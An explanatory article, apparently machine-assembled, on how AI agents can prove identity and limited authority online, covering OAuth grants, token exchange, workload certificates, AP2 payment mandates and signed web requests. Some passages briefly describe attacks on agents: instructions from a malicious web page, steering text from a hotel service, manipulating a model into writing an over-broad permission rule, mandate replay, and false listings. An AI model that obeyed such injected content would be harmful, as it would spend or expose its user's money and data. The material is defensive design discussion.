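# Identity, credentials and reputation for AI agents on the open internet

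## What a service needs to know about an unknown AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending requests or payments, towards a goal someone gave it. Agents now browse websites, buy goods and negotiate, often with businesses or other agents that have never dealt with them before. Strangers who trade offline can show a passport, a signed authorisation from an employer or a record of earlier deals. Engineers, companies and courts are working out what the equivalents should be for agents, which of them an agent should have to show, and whether they still work when anyone can make a thousand copies of an agent.

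A small purchase illustrates most of the difficulty. Ana tells her agent to buy a used camera for at most 300 euros. The agent finds one on the website of a seller that neither of them has dealt with before. Before paying, it hires a second agent, run by another company, to check whether the price is fair. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs her agent is its operator, and it may have built the agent on another company's model. The seller and the price-checking agent are counterparties of Ana's agent, meaning parties it deals with, and they know as little about her agent as it knows about them.

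### Four separate questions

A seller that gets an order for a camera from an unknown AI agent sees only a request over the internet. Before shipping the camera, the seller needs to know who sent the request, what the sender is allowed to do, how it has behaved, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose the seller establishes that the request comes from Ana's shopping agent. This is authentication, checking that a party controls the identity it claims. The seller still doesn't know whether Ana let the agent spend 280 euros or 30, which is a matter of authorization, deciding what a party is allowed to do. Conversely, Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that proof of an agent's authority need not include the identity of the person who gave it. The seller could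 take a payment that a bank guarantees and know nothing about Ana except her delivery address.

An agent can also behave badly without exceeding its permissions. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, an essay on agent credentials, describes a travel-booking agent that connects to a hotel service. The service sends the agent text that favours one hotel chain, and the agent recommends that chain, which it is permitted to do. Ana's price-checking agent could fail her in a similar way if its operator took commissions from sellers.

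A good record also doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. If the agent spends 340 euros, or buys a camera that does not exist, somebody has to explain what happened, stop the agent or refund the money. Accountability means being able to trace an act to a party that can be made to do one of those things. Flanagan regards liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent.

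Published lists of what an agent's identity should contain tend to mix these questions together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for a record of the running copy, its operator, the human or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its permission, and evidence for reconstructing its actions later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that let counterparties check whom they are dealing with, investigators attribute an act afterwards, and someone intervene more easily when a system malfunctions. The seller of one used camera needs only parts of this, and which parts depends on what the identity identifies.

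### Five things an identity can name

"Ana's agent" could refer to at least five things. The model is the underlying trained system, which its developer may supply to hundreds of companies. The software product is the model together with the instructions, tools and settings that a company has put around it. The instance is one running copy of that product, which may last only half an hour. The operator runs that copy, and the principal is Ana.

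*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes similar levels and matches each to the document that usually represents it. A model has a model card, a published description of its training and intended use. A configured agent has an agent card, a running process has a short-lived certificate, and authority from a person or organisation is recorded in an access token (the last two are explained below). Otsuka and colleagues warn that people who conflate the levels solve the wrong problem. For instance, a model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that a website is running the model it describes.

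Engineers who write internet standards have often blurred the product and the instance. In November 2026, two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of those standards, held a joint session at its meeting in San Francisco. One group maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize a program to act at another service without giving the program a password. The other, WIMSE, works on identities for running programs. According to Flanagan, the participants discussed how imprecise OAuth's identifiers have been about whether they refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task, and asks what the service at the other end needs to know about the sub-agent.

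The looseness did little harm when a program was a server that someone configured by hand and left running for years. McGuinness's *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients* uses a hypothetical incident to show the harm it can do now. A company uses a vendor's product called planner-agent. A copy of it, acting for an employee named Alice, reads 80,000 customer records and sends them to an outside address. Every check passes, because Alice approved the access, the permission is valid and the vendor registered the product properly. The log contains the product's name and Alice's, but it does not show which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call, whether another copy had started that one, or whether other customers' agents are affected. The company may have to either shut off planner-agent for everybody or wait.

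Registering every copy as a separate product would not help much. McGuinness estimates that 1,000 agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year, and a service could no longer tell which of them belonged to the same product. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted, instead keeps one registration for the platform and adds separate fields for the instance, the platform software and the model. A sub-agent's credentials would also identify the agent that started it, so a compromised copy could not hide its identity by starting another. This would let the vendor switch off one copy and leave the rest running, though it would not prevent the theft of the records.

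Sources disagree about how much of the problem is new. McGuinness notes that copies of Word and Outlook on millions of devices have long shared a few registrations, and the minutes of a June WIMSE meeting at the IETF (2026) record a similar view, that AI is software and nobody is starting from scratch. Otsuka and colleagues hold that identity for agents needs a design from first principles. The first view seems right about naming a running copy, since cloud companies already issue short-lived certificates to their own processes, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate authentication as the most mature part of the field. Conduct is harder to establish, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Proof of what an agent is therefore cannot guarantee how it will behave.

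With the five things apart, each of the seller's questions turns out to need a different one.

| Question | What the answer mainly has to name | In the camera purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | The instance | The running copy that agreed the price and is now paying |
| What may it do? | The principal | Ana, who allowed one camera at up to 300 euros |
| How has it behaved? | The software product, including its model | The shopping agent's earlier purchases for all its users |
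| Who answers? | The operator | The company that can stop the agent and refund money |

The record of past conduct belongs to the product, because a copy of the agent that started ninety seconds ago has none. Knowing only the model is not enough, since Ana's agent and the price checker may run on the same model and behave very differently. Even a product's record becomes outdated when the company changes the model or the instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore asks model developers to signal material changes, so that whoever vouched for an agent has to check it again.

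The operator's place in the last row is less certain. A running copy owns nothing and can't be sued, so the seller needs a person or company to hold responsible, but that could be Ana or the company that built the product instead of the operator. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs often capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation. Delegation is the grant by which a principal passes part of its authority to an agent, or one agent passes part to another. If the price checker gave Ana's agent a false figure, the seller's log would not show it.

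Sharing more information with a service can harm even an honest buyer. A permission that contains Ana's limit of 300 euros reveals to the seller how much she is willing to pay, and the seller may then raise the price of a camera from 260 euros to 299. Flanagan raises the wider concern that an agent's requests can reveal a person's purpose and constraints as well as their actions. A flight request, for example, could reveal that the traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. If several services can link an agent's activities to one another and to its user, they can build a profile that none of them needed for its own transaction.

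### Why passwords, addresses and browser names fall short

Websites already have ways of telling visitors apart, and the seller could try them on Ana's agent. A password requires an account, and Ana has none with this seller. If she had one and gave the agent her password, it could do everything she can do there, including changing the delivery address and exceeding the 300-euro limit. The seller's records would then show Ana as the buyer. According to *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, services typically log an agent's call so that it can't be distinguished from the user's own actions.

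Shared secrets between programs have the same defect. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and a service can't tell from the key who is using it. IDPro's *Assembly Required* calls static credentials of this kind an anti-pattern, an engineering term for a common solution that makes things worse.

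A seller can tell roughly where a request came from by its IP address, the number that directs traffic to a connection on the internet. A use-case draft from the IETF (2025) notes that relying on IP addresses is a problem because they rotate and many parties share one. Ana's agent may share its address with thousands of unrelated programs in a data centre, some of them used for scraping or fraud, so a seller who blocks the address blocks them all. If the operator moves the agent to another machine halfway through the purchase, the same agent will have a different address. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues more generally that an identity bound to an address or a device depends on temporary conditions.

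Browsers and other programs also send a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. The sender can write anything in it. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the working group on Web Bot Auth (a scheme for signing web requests), describes a less obvious problem. Many agents drive an ordinary browser such as Chromium, so a single string has to describe both the browser and the agent. Ana's agent could send Chromium's usual string, which would be accurate about the browser, and the seller would learn nothing about the agent.

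### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Most proposals for a better method use public-key signatures. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, such as an offer of 280 euros for the camera at 7:02. The seller uses the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this message and that nobody has altered it since. The program never has to send the private key to anyone, as it would a password.

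The check does not reveal who the holder is. Any process can generate a key pair, and as McGuinness stresses, a key that nobody vouches for shows only that its holder sent the request. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website. The broader term verifiable credential covers signed statements about a party, such as "this company operates this agent", which anyone who trusts the issuer can check.

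Either kind of statement is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. An agent company that vouches for running copies of its own agent is repeating its internal records, and McGuinness's draft forbids it to present this as independent attestation.

An access token is a data object that a service accepts as proof of a limited permission. After Ana consents, a service she already uses, such as her payment provider, can issue her agent a token for one purchase of at most 300 euros, valid until midnight. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares the common type, the bearer token, to cash, because a thief who takes it can often spend it. A safer type is bound to a key. Whoever presents it must also prove control of the matching private key, so a thief who steals only the token cannot use it. Binding a token to a key does not protect against an agent that has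 taken its instructions from a malicious web page, because that agent holds the right key and will sign the requests it has been told to make.

### When a new identity costs almost nothing

Key pairs are free, and names can be nearly free. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes how a program can register itself on the spot with a server it has had no contact with. The program supplies its own name and logo, and the server has nothing to check them against, so anyone can register anything. A newer proposal has the program identify itself by a web address where its details are published, which at least ties it to whoever controls that address. Web addresses are also cheap, which matters most for reputation, the use of a record or score of past conduct to predict future conduct.

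In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence meant for many parties. The company behind the price checker could create 500 agents and have each give the price checker a glowing review.

Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. A price-checking agent that has cheated a hundred buyers could return under another name and look the same as an honest newcomer.

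There are five proposals for what Ana's agent should have to show the seller: a signed permission from Ana, a signature on its web requests, a link to a legally responsible person or company, a public record of its past conduct, or nothing beyond what an ordinary browser shows. Their supporters disagree about whether reputation can work when new identities are so easy to create, whether agents will identify themselves as agents to sites that may turn them away, and whether identifying an agent makes anyone accountable for what it does.

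## Giving agents limited, signed permission from the user

Many engineers who work on OAuth and on identities for running programs think AI agents need little that is new. Programs have called other companies' services on behalf of users for years, and standards exist for giving such a program limited permission, checking which program is calling and revoking its access. Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the IETF, define an agent as a running program that repeatedly consults a language model and a set of tools until it finishes its task. They match each part of agent authentication and authorization to a standard that companies already use, and propose no new protocol.

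*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth), also treats an agent that calls an outside service as an ordinary client program. For South, the central issue for the service is whether this agent may perform this action for this party at this time. A name matters mainly because it helps settle that. The camera seller does not need Ana's name or her agent's if it can establish that somebody with the money has permitted the purchase. Kasselman and colleagues still require every agent to have a unique identifier, because nobody can attach a permission to a program they cannot distinguish from others.

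This position is attractive because engineers have spent more than a decade finding security flaws in OAuth, and a new protocol for agents would start without the benefit of that work. How well the position holds up depends on how many parties there are between Ana and the service that decides whether to allow the agent's request.

### An OAuth grant for Ana's agent

Suppose Ana wants her agent to pay from her account at a payment provider. The provider runs an authorization server, which issues permissions, and a payment service, which moves the money. Kasselman and colleagues require agents to obtain a user's permission through the authorization code grant, which works as follows.

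1. The agent opens a page at the authorization server in Ana's browser. Its request contains the agent's identifier, the permission it wants and a hash of a random secret. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data change and from which nobody can work back to the original.
2. Ana logs in and sees which program is asking for what. She types her password on the provider's own page, so the agent does not receive it.
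3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
4. The agent sends the server the code and the secret. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so somebody who had intercepted only the code could not use it.
5. The server issues an access token. The agent attaches the token to its payment request, and the payment service checks it before paying.

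The token is usually a signed block of text with named fields. Ana's might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the payment service learns |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | Ana's account | Whose money this is |
| client_id | The shopping agent | Which product asked for permission |
| act (actor) | Running copy 7f3 | Which party is acting for Ana now |
| aud (audience) | The payment service | Whether the token is meant for it |
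| scope | payments | What kind of action Ana allowed |
| exp (expiry) | Midnight tonight | When to stop accepting the token |

The provider signed the token and Ana signed nothing, so the signature proves only that the provider believes she consented. That is enough for the provider's own payment service. The seller doesn't see the token, because it is addressed to someone else. The seller receives 280 euros without learning about the 300-euro limit, which suits Ana, but it also has no evidence of her consent if she later disputes the purchase.

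Ana has to be at her screen to give this grant. If the agent finds a better camera at 320 euros while she is asleep, it needs a way to ask her later. South's whitepaper recommends an OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent sends a request through the authorization server to Ana's phone, with a short message explaining what it wants to do, and carries on with other work until she replies. Otsuka and colleagues object that this is too slow for autonomous agents. Both seem right, but about different agents. One question about a camera is easy to answer, but a person who gets forty such questions a day will start approving them without reading them.

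### Making the permission precise and hard to steal

The word "payments" in the scope field is too broad, since it would cover a 3,000-euro television. RFC 9396, one of the IETF's numbered standards documents, lets a program send a structured description of what it wants instead of a single word. Ana's agent could ask for one payment, in euros, of at most 300, for photographic equipment. The server can show her those details on the consent page and copy them into the token, and the payment service can then compare each request with them. RFC 9396 leaves services to define the fields for each type of request. A payment provider will certainly define a field for the amount, but it may not define one for "in good condition".

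The other weakness is that tokens can be stolen. RFC 9449 describes one defense, which binds the token to a key. The server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. With every request, the agent sends a short statement signed with its private key. The statement contains the type of request, its destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. It does not cover the body of the request, which contains the amount, so a program between the agent and the payment service could change 280 to 299 without invalidating the signature. Only the limit in the token would prevent a larger increase.

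A token can also leak after it reaches a service. Large services consist of many small programs that pass requests to one another. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or a crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. They propose replacing the general token, as it enters the service, with one that covers only the current transaction.

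All this depends on the provider having some idea what the shopping agent is. With automatic registration, the provider learns little about the agent, and South adds that an attacker can overwhelm the server by registering in bulk. In the web-address approach that Parecki favours, the server fetches a file, called a client metadata document, from the program's address. The file lists the program's name and the places where the server may send one-time codes. An impostor can copy the address but will not receive the code, because the server sends it only to a place on the list. The protection is weaker for an agent that runs on Ana's own laptop, where another program might listen at the same local address.

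### Proving which copy is calling

OAuth describes what Ana allowed. To show which of the vendor's thousands of running copies of the agent is using that permission, Kasselman and colleagues use workload identity, in which a company's infrastructure names and certifies the programs it runs. The most widely used scheme is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and the IETF's WIMSE group is building on it. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the name of the company that runs Ana's agent, and a path that identifies one program.

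Before a copy gets a certificate, the infrastructure checks evidence about it, a step called attestation. The evidence may come from a security chip, a measurement of the software or the system that started the copy. In the weakest case, it is just the operator's assertion. The certificate expires quickly, and the infrastructure renews it automatically. If something goes wrong with copy 7f3, the company can stop renewing its certificate without having to notify every service that might have accepted it.

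Two programs can show each other these certificates when they open a connection. But if a gateway or load balancer between them closes the connection and opens a new one, the service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. The WIMSE group has therefore designed proof tokens, and the agent signs a new one for each message. A proof token can include a hash of the OAuth access token, so the service can check that copy 7f3 sent this message under the permission Ana gave.

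Like any proof of identity, such a certificate does not guarantee how the program will behave. It is also most useful to those who already trust the trust domain that issued it. Inside one company, everybody relies on the same infrastructure to assign names correctly. But a seller that has never heard of the company running Ana's agent learns only that this company identifies the caller as 7f3.

The most prominent official project in this area also starts from the company side. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, describes a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) described the project's focus as applying identity standards and best practices to agents, and Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls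 for AI agents* reports that the paper's questions concerned agents with access to enterprise systems. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session held in November.

NIST has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online hub. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST will release material and take feedback on a rolling basis instead of through fixed comment periods. In a post that draws on the comments, NIST largely agrees with the OAuth engineers that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades, and that organisations will do better to build on the existing standards. I would not read too much into this for Ana's case, because advice for a company that controls both the agent and the systems it enters does not settle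 what two strangers should accept from each other. Otsuka and colleagues also noted in April that the concept paper contained no implementation guidance.

### A permission that any service can check

An ordinary OAuth token is of use mainly to the service it is addressed to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want Ana's agent to carry a permission that a stranger can check as well. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's login standard, and uses three tokens:

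- The user's ID token is the one people already use to sign in to websites. It comes from an OpenID provider, the company that checks Ana's login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its abilities, its limitations and its links to other systems.
- The delegation token connects them. It contains hashes of the other two, what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether Ana has withdrawn it. Ana signs this one herself.

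A service that trusts the OpenID provider can check that the three tokens belong together. South and colleagues show why the agent's description matters with the example of a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal under basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a physician can. The agent cannot process video, so it makes a diagnosis without a specialist's recorded assessment and adds a standard caveat that everybody overlooks. If its token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the recording.

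Writing the permission down is the harder part. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources (this folder, that database), and argue for enforcing the resource limits with ordinary software. A user might write that the agent can edit everything about one project except the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal rule, which the user corrects and approves. After that, no prompt, however cleverly worded, can get the agent into a financial folder. The approach depends on the model translating the user's instructions correctly, and South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work. They also acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing a rule that allows too much.

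This approach has other acknowledged drawbacks for an agent that compares shops. The agent may have to sign in separately at each service. The OpenID provider handles every sign-in, so it can track the agent across shops and build a profile of Ana. Verifiable credentials would avoid this intermediary, but they would require rebuilding functions that OpenID Connect already has.

### When one agent hires another

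Ana's agent has hired a price checker from another company. Suppose the checker needs recent sale prices from a marketplace where Ana has an account, and her agent has a token that lets it both read prices and place orders there. Handing over that token would let the checker buy things.

RFC 8693 defines token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The checker presents the agent's token and proof of its own identity to an authorization server, and asks for a token that covers only reading prices. Part of the new token would look like this:

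```json
"sub": "ana",
"scope": "read_prices",
"act": {
  "sub": "price-checker",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is the party making the current request, and the inner actor is the one that acted before it. If the checker hired a third agent, the token would gain another layer. Without the actor field, the marketplace's log would list only Ana.

Each step in such a chain should be able to narrow the permission but never widen it. If S₀ is the set of actions Ana allowed, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets passed to the next two agents, then S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂. Otherwise an agent at the end of the chain could do things Ana never agreed to. Narrowing also limits the damage when an attacker takes over an agent. For example, a hijacked price checker that can only read prices cannot order anything.

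Narrowing each sub-agent's permission does not by itself keep total spending within a budget. If Ana's agent has 300 euros and lets two sub-agents spend 200 each, neither has a higher limit than the agent, but together they can spend 400, so somebody has to keep a running total.

The case for existing standards is weakest on whether a distant service can check how the permission was narrowed. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors in a token as information only, and has no rules for validating the path from one exchange to the next. This hardly matters if the marketplace's own server issued every token in the chain, because that server can compare the new request with the old permission. But if the checker's company issued the last token, the marketplace sees a valid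 signature and the words "on behalf of Ana", and cannot tell whether Ana's agent passed on the right to read prices, the right to place orders or nothing at all.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a requirements document for the WIMSE group, distinguishes two obstacles. The marketplace has to obtain the public key of a company it has never dealt with, which shared infrastructure could solve. It also has to know that the key belongs to the real company of that name. Reece argues that no mechanism fully removes the second obstacle, but that the two parties only have to overcome it once and can build on that trust afterwards.

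A service could settle many doubts by asking the company that first issued the permission, but Reece wants services to be able to decide without asking. A call on every request is slow, fails when the company's server is down, and reveals to the company where Ana's agent is shopping. Without the call, though, a permission Ana cancelled at noon may still work at 12:10. As a compromise, Reece proposes that services keep a local list of cancelled permissions and refuse requests once the list is older than a set limit.

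Checking only the agent's permission is also unsafe. Suppose the marketplace lets the price checker read customers' purchase histories, and someone tricks it into reading Ben's while it is working for Ana. The request would pass because the checker is allowed to read histories, even though Ana is not entitled to see Ben's. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Reece would have the service check both the agent's permission and the principal's every time, and would make it impossible for an agent along the way to swap one principal for another unnoticed.

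Several proposals would let the service see the whole chain. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, has each party sign a grant to the next, and defines the check as a function:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

C is the set of credentials that the agent presents, π its proof that it controls the matching keys, Δ the ordered chain of grants leading back to a party the service trusts, P the service's own policy, and S up-to-date information on cancelled grants. The answer is true only if every condition holds, including that no grant exceeds the one before it. The marketplace can compare two grants only if both use terms it understands. It can easily tell that 20 euros is less than 300, but it is less clear whether "research the market" includes "read purchase histories".

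A complete chain also reveals who hired whom, which companies may prefer to keep private. Prasad and colleagues therefore define six versions of their scheme that disclose different amounts of the chain. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) is working on a more basic need, a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. These are all drafts or designs. Reece concluded in August 2026 that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service check, on its own, a narrowing chain that began in another organisation. Otsuka and colleagues reached much the same view of OAuth, finding that it works well for one step of delegation but lacks support for several. Existing standards therefore cover most of what Ana, her agent and her payment provider need, but it is premature to claim the same for the price checker.

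Even a perfect chain covers only the permissions that an agent presents. If Ana's agent also controls a browser in which she is logged in to the marketplace, it can ignore its limited token and click "buy" as Ana. Reece leaves this problem out of scope but stresses that the requirements assume an agent has no such way around the token. Many consumer agents that work through a browser do have this kind of access.

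### Tying the permission to one purchase

Authorizing a purchase is a narrower problem than authorizing agents in general, because a purchase has an amount, a seller and a moment at which it is complete. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's permissions are signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller, and a Payment Mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using these documents in a related shopping protocol called UCP, says the Checkout Mandate protects the business and the Payment Mandate protects the funds.

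Each mandate has an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which authorizes one finished purchase. If Ana is present, she simply approves the closed mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version from April 2026, her agent can also buy the camera while she is away:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The one for payment sets a maximum of 30000, since AP2 counts in cents, and an expiry at midnight. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
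2. Ana reads the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, for instance with her fingerprint.
3. The agent finds a camera at 280 euros. The seller signs a checkout document with the item, the price and the terms.
4. The agent makes two closed mandates, puts a hash of the seller's document in each, and signs them with its own key.
5. Ana's payment provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks that 28000 is within the limit and issues a payment token for this purchase.
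6. The seller receives the token and the Checkout Mandates. It checks that the hash matches the document it signed and that the camera meets Ana's conditions, and then collects the money.

An agent that had agreed to pay 340 euros would fail at step 5. If the seller raised the price after step 3, the hash would change and the mandates would no longer match. At the end both sides hold signed receipts, so the seller has the evidence of consent that the plain OAuth grant did not provide.

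AP2 also reduces the risk that the seller will see Ana's limit and raise its price. The limit is in the Payment Mandate, which a company does not receive just for being the seller, and agents must show each recipient only the conditions it has to check. The protection is incomplete because AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a large shop that processes its own payments would also receive the Payment Mandate.

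The signature in step 2 may not be Ana's own. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign for her if the seller and the payment provider have that company on a list of trusted companies. Ana then doesn't have to manage a key, but the permission is once again a company's statement that she agreed. A new agent company that is on nobody's list will also find it hard to sell anything.

A used camera is awkward to buy through this system. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a condition on items as a list of acceptable product identifiers, which suits a particular shoe in two colours. Ana wants any decent camera, and each used one is a separate listing that may not exist yet when she signs. A seller that is unsure whether it can meet such an open request may require her to come back and confirm. The specification also leaves out of scope any agent that passes its mandate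 on to another shopping agent.

AP2 has competitors. OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol thirteen days after AP2's announcement, and *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as connecting an AI model directly to a merchant's checkout and to a single payment system. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests.

### Using one permission twice

A valid signature stays valid however many times somebody presents it. Four engineers at eBay found that the first version of AP2 did not require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, 2026). A mandate can be reused by accident. If Ana's agent sends its payment, the connection times out and the agent tries again, she can be charged twice and pay 560 euros for one camera. An attacker could also deliberately reuse a mandate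 copied from a log, or redirect a mandate meant for the camera seller to a different shop that uses the same payment processor.

Lan and colleagues put a checkpoint in front of the payment system that adds two tests. One compares a hash in the mandate with a hash that the checkpoint computes from the request it has just received:

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. If a request goes to another merchant, the hashes differ and the checkpoint rejects the request. The other test uses a single-use number in each mandate. The checkpoint looks up the number and marks it as used in one operation, so two copies arriving at the same instant cannot both get through.

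In simulations, a checkpoint that tested only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. Adding both a one-time number and a merchant check stopped them all, but neither was enough alone. With only the one-time number, an attacker could still redirect a mandate before its first use, and with only the merchant check, the same merchant could charge twice. The full procedure took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

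The simulated attacks were exactly the ones that the two tests rule out by design, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment does show that the protection adds little overhead. However, each mandate must be used within a fixed period, 60 seconds in the main design. The checkpoint remembers each number for that long and rejects any older mandate. This suits a closed mandate, which an agent makes and uses at once. Ana's open mandate has to last until midnight, so someone must keep track of it for much longer.

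*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version of AP2 adds defences against replay. The sample closed mandates in AP2's documentation name an intended recipient and contain a one-time number. AP2 also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. It is odd to rely on the agent to follow this rule, because AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Ana's payment provider, which receives every Payment Mandate, is better placed to notice a second attempt.

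Aviv and colleagues then catalogued 48 threats to the new version and rated eight of them as high in at least one way of deploying it. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker often doesn't need to forge or reuse anything. AP2 protects a mandate once someone has signed it, but it doesn't protect the product listings, tool results and messages from other agents that led up to the signature. If the listing for Ana's camera is false, her agent can agree to pay 280 euros for a box of bricks, and every check in the protocol will still succeed.

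## Signing web requests so that sites can recognise an agent

Ana's agent loads the camera seller's home page, searches the listings and opens some photographs before it has found anything to buy. It has no payment permission to present yet, and the seller can't tell whether the visitor is a buyer's agent, a competitor copying prices or a fraudster looking for weak points.

Google and Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites, want agents to sign these ordinary requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this would work. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the draft for the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group.

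### Why an honest operator would want recognition

More than half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare is now automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), and AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Many sites run software that blocks bots, and it can easily block Ana's agent too. Google's reCAPTCHA team, which makes tests for telling people from bots, argued in slides for an IETF meeting in July 2025 that agents are "guilty by association" with abusive automation. The team thought everybody's incentives were aligned, because users want to hand over tasks, agent companies want those tasks to succeed, and sites want customers, including those who send an agent. It saw the anti-abuse systems as the obstacle.

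That seems right for the camera seller, who earns the same 280 euros whether a person or an agent buys the camera, but less clearly right for a site that makes its money by showing advertisements to people.

Even a willing seller needs a more reliable way to recognise an agent than a User-Agent string or a shared IP address. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major point out that this is expensive, takes specialist knowledge, and may leave the operator with the previous owner's bad reputation. It could also agree a secret with each site, but nobody can do that with every site on the web, and the secret becomes less safe with each site that holds it. They therefore require a method that works between parties with no earlier relationship. Its main purpose is only to let a site tell that it is dealing with the same party as before.

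The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* group limits its work to websites meant mainly for people. The work covers search crawlers and agents that act for users, but excludes interfaces between agents, authentication of the user, and reputation. Ana's agent could use this standard to sign its visit to the camera shop, but the group is not designing it for the agent's dealings with the price checker.

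### How an agent signs a request

A web request begins with headers, which are named lines of information for the site. Meunier and Major's scheme uses three of them. If Ana's agent opened a camera listing, its request might look like this (with the key's fingerprint and the signature shortened):

```http
GET /cameras/1182 HTTP/1.1
Host: camera-seller.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopping-agent.example"
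Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796454120;
                 expires=1796457720;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the address where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, when the agent made it, when it expires and which key the agent used. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970, and here they are an hour apart. Signature contains the signature itself. A request can have more than one signature, so the label sig1 shows which entries in the three headers belong together.

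The check works as follows.

1. Before any of this, the operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on its domain.
2. The agent writes out the items listed in Signature-Input with their values and signs that text with the private key. In this example the items are the seller's domain name, which the draft calls the authority, and the agent's own address. The signature also covers the list itself and the two times.
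3. The seller reads the address in Signature-Agent and fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches keyid and uses it to check the signature and the expiry time.
5. If everything matches, the seller can record the address and apply whatever policy it has for that address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

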